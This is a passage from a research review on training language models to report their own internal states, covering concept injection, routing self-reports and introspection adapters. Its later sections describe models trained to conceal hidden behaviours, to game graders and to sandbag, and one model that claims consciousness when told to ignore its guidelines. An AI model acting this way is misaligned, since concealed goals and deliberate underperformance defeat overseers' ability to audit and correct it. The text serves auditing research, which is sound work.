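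Preference training then made OLMo less likely to claim an inner life. When asked directly, it claimed one in 25.2% of answers after SFT and 12.4% after DPO. The finished assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. It referred to itself as an AI in 33.8% of continuations with the chat template and 5.2% without it. The learned self-description thus depends heavily on whether the model is writing in the Assistant's turn, as the entropy gap does after SFT.

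Šekrst argues that neither the denials nor the claims are evidence for what they describe, since training selects sentences without regard to any internal state. The study adds, however, that knowing where the form of a sentence comes from doesn't prove that no internal state contributes to it. People also learn from others how to talk about their feelings. Post-training can supply the words "I detect an injected thought" while a disturbance in the activations determines when the model uses them. Researchers can test whether this happens by changing the activations, but not by counting phrases in a corpus.

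These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and Dolma only approximates the corpus that OLMo 2 used. Larger models trained on more recent web pages may learn more about assistants before post-training begins.

### Changing what pretraining rewards

The argument from incentives depends on how developers choose the training text, and a different choice could make recognising its own writing lower the network's loss. Developers could periodically have the network write documents, mix these with documents by other authors, and label each one by whether the network wrote it. If half of the documents were its own, a network that recognised them perfectly would have a loss ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) lower on each label than one that could not tell them apart. The network would still only be predicting the next token.

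If such a network learned to recognise its text, the obstacle in ordinary pretraining would be the data, not the objective. But it might recognise the text by style alone, which would be weak evidence about whether it could report a state that does not affect the text. Developers could also remove everything written by or about chatbots from the pretraining data. Pythia's training came close to this, and it shows where the vocabulary of self-description comes from, but not whether a network without that vocabulary can detect a change in its own activations.

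To test that, researchers could take a large base model trained only on human writing and prompt it without changing its weights. The prompt would contain a series of solved trials, some with a real injection and some without, followed by a new trial with a concept that had not appeared before. They would also give the model a task of the same form about something visible, such as whether a sentence contains a French word, to check that it can learn from such examples. The injections would have to be moderate and in the middle layers, because a strong one near the input leaves a trace even in an untrained network. If the base model learned the visible task but stayed at chance on the injections, while its post-trained version learned both, the ability would very probably come from post-training. If the base model reliably reported new injections, and also disturbances of a kind absent from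 the examples, pretraining would have produced the ability without rewarding it.

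## Training models to report their own states

If a model doesn't report its internal states, developers can try to teach it by asking questions about its activations and training it on the right answers. The model may learn to read its activations, or it may just learn which answers usually go with which texts, since that also lowers the training loss. To tell which it learned, researchers can change the activations, keep the text the same and check whether the report changes.

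### Teaching a model to notice injections

Concept injection suits this purpose because it changes the model's internal state without changing the text. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, finetuned seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report injections and name the concept. They added each vector only at the last token of the prompt, so the models wrote nearly all of their answer after the injection ended. In half of the training examples, the model had to name the injected concept. In the other half, the correct answer was negative because the prompt suggested the wrong concept, the vector was random noise, or there was no injection.

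Before finetuning, Qwen 2.5 7B detected 0.6% of injected concepts. Afterwards, it detected 85.5% and named 71.4% in a test on 121 concepts that had not appeared in training. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 95.5%, but Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%. None of the seven models reported an injection in trials where no concept was injected.

The reports clearly depend on the state, but on a rather specific feature of it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa compare the task to a textbook problem in signal detection. Suppose the activation h varies around an average μ(x) that depends on the text x, with covariance Σ. The best detector for a known vector v then computes

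s = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ(x))

and reports an injection when s exceeds a threshold. It subtracts what the text would lead one to expect and measures how far the rest points along v, giving less weight to directions that vary a lot anyway. Such a detector should work only above a certain strength and only for vectors similar to the ones it knows.

Both predictions held in Gemma 2 9B. Detection rose from 0% to 94% when the strength went from 0.5 to 2. Concept vectors computed by other methods were detectable in 64% to 96% of trials if they pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, and in at most 9% if they didn't. The model had learned to recognise one family of vectors, which is less than noticing any kind of tampering. (It also ignored random vectors, but the training had taught it to.)

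Inside the finetuned network, the disturbances caused by different concepts gradually converged on one direction. Before finetuning, the model already transformed injected vectors in a similarly regular way, but inserting the result into the finetuned model didn't trigger a report. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the finetuning redirected an existing computation.

Training the models to detect injections did not make them more resistant to steering. When the researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, the finetuned versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals, partly because the originals often wrote gibberish under strong steering while the finetuned versions stayed fluent. Finetuning also lowered Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0% and, even without steering, raised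 the larger Qwen model's rate of complying with harmful requests from 1% to 23%.

### Which sentence, and how strongly

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to locate an injection. They avoided yes-or-no questions because injection made the 8B model lean towards "yes" as strongly when asked whether humans can breathe underwater as when asked about the injection. In an appendix, they take the near-perfect correlation (0.999) between the shifts on the two questions as proof of genuine sensitivity, but a general bias towards "yes" would produce equal shifts on both.

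In each training example, researchers injected a vector into one of ten numbered sentences and trained the model to give that sentence's number. The text doesn't reveal where the injection is, so a model that relied on it would be right 10% of the time. Averaged over layers and strengths, the 1B model's accuracy on new concepts rose from 9.6% to 60.6%, the 3B model's from 14.4% to 34.7%, and the 8B model's from 16.8% to 28.3%. At their best settings, the two larger models had already located every injection before the training, so they mainly learned to do it at more settings. Training the 1B model on random noise instead of concept vectors raised its accuracy only to 14.9%.

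Every training example contained an injection, so the models learned to say where an injection was but had no chance to learn to tell whether one was present.

Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill carried over to a task the model wasn't trained on, in which it must say which of two sentences received the stronger injection. The 1B model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing gives 50%, so the average after training doesn't show that the model can compare strengths. The best combination of layer and strengths is better evidence, because it reached 100%, against 49.9% before training. But the test had 18 combinations, so the other 17 must have averaged about 49%.

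### A single trained vector

Finetuning on this scale can create a new detector. Macar and colleagues made this less likely by freezing all the weights of Gemma 3 27B and training only one vector, which they added to the output of a single feed-forward layer. The training covered 400 concepts, with equal numbers of injection trials and controls. On 100 new concepts, the best vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and the share of injections that the model both detected and named by 54.7 points. The model still made no false reports.

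The trained vector is the same whether or not anyone has injected a concept, so it can't tell the model which kind of trial it is in. That information has to come from the rest of the network. In a simplified picture, the model says "yes" when

s + b > 0

where s is the evidence of an injection and b the constant contribution of the trained vector. If injections usually produce more evidence than ordinary text does, a larger b can turn many wrong "no" answers into "yes" without causing false reports.

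Macar and colleagues think the vector mostly amplifies mechanisms the model already had and makes the model more assertive in its reports. The vector helped even when the injection came in a later layer than the vector, and the pattern of which layers worked best stayed much the same. Refusal training appears to suppress such reports.

### Reporting what the network normally does

Geiping trained models to report states that arise whenever they process text, unlike injected concepts, which are absent in ordinary use. He calls this ability proprioception, after the human sense of where one's limbs are. People can check that sense by looking at their limbs, but there is no comparable way to check a report about a mood.

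He sets three criteria. First, the reported state must exist independently of the report, and an observer with full access to the computation must be able to verify it. Second, the state must be internal, meaning that the model's text doesn't show it, although someone might still infer it with enough computation. Third, a natural change in the state must change the report even if the visible text stays the same.

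Geiping's main example comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token. He asked, for instance, which expert the router in layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". He also asked about the probabilities of the next token, their entropy, and what the logit lens would show in a middle layer.

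His main model, LFM2.5-8B, has 32 experts per layer, so a random guess about the top expert is right 3.1% of the time. A better comparison is a lookup table that gives the most frequent training answer for the same token, layer and question. The table below shows the percentage of correct answers after training a separate model for each group of four questions.

| Question about a given token | Chance | Lookup | Trained model |
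|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ranked first | 3.1 | 19.0 | 62.8 |
| Expert at another given rank | 3.1 | 8.6 | 26.5 |
| Top expert's share of the routing weight | 1.0 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| Nearest word with the same top expert | <0.01 | 19.8 | 35.7 |
| Next token at a given rank | <0.01 | 9.1 | 38.2 |
| Likeliest next token that did not follow | <0.01 | 14.1 | 67.9 |
| Probability of the token that followed | 1.0 | 26.3 | 36.1 |
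| Entropy of the prediction | 5.6 | 21.8 | 53.8 |
| Logit lens: token at a given rank | <0.01 | 2.3 | 13.9 |
| Logit lens: probability of the token that followed | 1.0 | 76.5 | 78.1 |
| Logit lens: entropy | 5.6 | 18.8 | 24.5 |
| Layer at which the final prediction settles | 4.2 | 40.2 | 42.1 |

Accuracy on the logit-lens probability was 78.1%, far above the chance rate of 1% but only slightly above the 76.5% that the lookup table gets without using the network's internal states. The trained models did far better than the table on the top expert, the most likely alternative token and the entropy. A model trained only to name the top expert was right 70.5% of the time overall, and 62.5% of the time on the questions that the lookup table got wrong.

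The skill also worked outside the training format. The model could answer routing questions about tokens further back in the conversation than those in training, and about its own previous answers to such questions. Other mixture-of-experts models also learned to report their routing, including a Qwen model with 256 experts per layer, though some did much better than others on their own earlier replies.

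### Why the labels have to be current

Finetuning changes the model's weights, which changes the states it is learning to report. Suppose expert 5 ranked first for "cat" when Geiping recorded the answer, but expert 9 ranks first now. A model that reads its router correctly will say 9 and be penalised. The outdated label teaches the model to guess from the text, because it can only arrive at 5 by learning which expert usually goes with "cat" in such a context.

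Geiping avoids this by taking each label from the same pass through the network that he uses to compute the loss, instead of storing labels. In the first stage, the model completes fixed answer templates. In the second, it replies to an ordinary request and then answers a question about a token in the conversation. Geiping finds the right answer by running the whole exchange through the current network. He also gives examples that the lookup table gets right only a tenth of the usual weight, so the model gains little by memorising typical answers.

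Many of the correct answers changed during training, and in those cases the finished model mostly gave the current answer rather than the original one.

The harm from outdated labels must depend on how many of them are wrong. If one label in ten has changed, a model that reports its current state will still match the recorded label nine times out of ten, so training will mostly reward reporting the current state. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama on measurements of its habits. Those habits shifted during training, yet Llama's descriptions fit the new habits better than the old ones.

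### Changing the routing but not the text

A model could give current answers about its routing without reading its router. With fixed weights, the text determines the routing almost completely, so a model that had learned in detail which contexts lead to which expert would also give such answers.

Geiping found a natural way to separate the two. When two experts are nearly tied, tiny rounding differences can decide which one ranks first. These differences depend on whether the software processes a conversation alone or with others, so the same text can lead to different experts. In such cases the model usually named one of the two tied experts, but it was effectively guessing which one ranked first. His third criterion describes this situation, and the trained model doesn't meet it there. However, the difference is extremely small, so a model that reads its router only coarsely would also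 fail.

He also changed the routing artificially. Models that had gone through both training stages still named the new top expert more often than chance, but when that expert was chosen at random, they showed no reliable sign of detecting the change. This exception weakens the result because a model that infers the routing from the text will sometimes name the runner-up by mistake, which counts as a correct answer if the intervention has moved the runner-up into first place. Choosing the replacement at random removes this advantage.

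So Geiping's models have learned a lot about their own routing that a reader of the text could not know. It is less clear whether their answers depend on the routing decision in the particular run they are asked about.

### What the training changes elsewhere

Training on all twelve questions left LFM2.5's score on school mathematics almost unchanged (83.4% before, 83.2% after), but its score on harder problems fell from 88.8% to 81.8%. Training on the logit-lens questions alone cut its accuracy on trivia from 68.5% to 39.0%. The model's honesty and handling of harmful requests changed little overall, but it became less likely to claim human attributes such as a body. Linear probes worked about as well after the training as before, though Geiping had wondered whether it would make the network's states easier for outsiders to interpret.

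Geiping also tested other kinds of self-report. In 2023, Ethan Perez and Robert Long had proposed training models on questions about themselves that researchers can check, in the hope that accuracy would carry over to questions they can't check. Geiping's results offer little support for this. The model trained on all twelve questions was no better at predicting its own behaviour (39.9%, against 41.3% before training). In a concept-injection test, it went from never reporting an injection to reporting 11.5% of them, but it also made false reports in 8.0% of controls. After training on token probabilities and entropy alone, the model claimed injections more often but was no better at detecting them, reporting one in 20.6% of injection trials and 34.9% of controls.

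### Explaining computations and decisions

Other researchers have trained models to explain what they compute or why they make their decisions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li and colleagues (2026) used the findings of interpretability tools as the correct answers. According to Geiping, they froze the model under study and trained an explainer model to predict those findings. The labels don't go out of date because the frozen model never changes. But even if the explainer starts as an identical copy of that model, training soon changes it, so it is then describing an earlier version of itself.

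In two of their three tasks, the researchers also include the frozen model's state in the explainer's input, which lets them change the state without changing the words. If the explanation also changes, the explainer is using the state, but it is a state the researchers gave it. Geiping places the method halfway between self-report and an external decoder.

A follow-up by Guo and colleagues, *Introspective Coupling* (2026), includes training on the model's current behaviour. According to its subtitle, self-explanation training follows changes in behaviour even when the labels stay fixed. If so, outdated labels do less harm in this kind of training than Geiping's argument implies, possibly because a habit shapes many answers, which gives a model more evidence about it than about a single routing decision.

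Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own decisions. Geiping classes this as reporting on behaviour, since outsiders can observe the decisions, and notes that the training used previously recorded examples. To apply the test here, researchers have to change the process behind the decision. They could take a model that chooses hotels mainly by price, finetune it to care more about noise, and then ask it the same question about its reasons. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau found components shared between choosing and reporting, which suggests that an accurate reporter's answer would also change. But the finetuning might also store a new self-description that the model can repeat without drawing on the decision process, so a changed answer alone wouldn't show that the model was reporting on that process.

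### Adapters that make models confess

Developers would also like to know about traits that a model has picked up in finetuning and doesn't mention. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, finetuned copies of Llama-3.3-70B to have one known behaviour each, such as playing down fire risks or making spelling worse when asked to correct it. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights that works with all of the copies. If Δᵢ stands for the finetuning that gives copy i its behaviour bᵢ, and A for the adapter, the training adjusts only A, so that

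model + Δᵢ + A, when asked about itself, describes bᵢ

A second round of training with DPO favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

The main test used AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours and extra training not to confess them. An AI agent that could use the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts, with ten guesses per attempt, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter itself gave at least some correct answers for 50 of the 56 models.

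Every model gets the same question, so any difference in their answers must come from their weights. The adapter passes the test in the sense that the report depends on what finetuning changed, but this doesn't show that the model observes its behaviour. The adapter may only be putting into words a trace that finetuning left, as with the models that called their own code insecure.

Some of the results fit this explanation. Nine models had learned to answer encrypted harmful requests in the same cipher. With the adapter, they admitted complying with harmful requests in 7% to 28% of answers, depending on the model, but they did not mention the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the cipher's name had appeared only in the users' messages, which the models had not learned to write. Another model had learned dozens of habits, all aimed at getting high scores from the system that graded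 its answers. It admitted 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never stated their shared aim.

The adapter also works better on changes to the model than on existing traits. The model described a hidden behaviour in 22% to 26% of answers when the researchers added the behaviour after training the adapter, but in only 8% to 10% when the behaviour was already present in the model on which they trained it. Without an adapter, the rate was zero in both cases.

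For its reports to be useful, a model must also report nothing when there is nothing to report, and the adapters do badly at this. Clean models, which have no implanted behaviour, falsely report one when the adapter is attached, often one from the adapter's training set. This is unsurprising, because Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter only on copies with something to report, so "nothing unusual" was never the right answer. Macar and colleagues included as many trials without an injection as with one, and their model made no false reports.

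False confessions make any confession weaker evidence for an auditor. Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that deliberately underperform on certain tests (sandbagging). With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' answers contained a claim of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of answers from models with other hidden behaviours. A single claim therefore roughly doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. If one model in ten is sandbagging, a claim raises the probability from 10% to about 19%. Asking again doesn't help if a model that isn't sandbagging repeats the same false confession each time.
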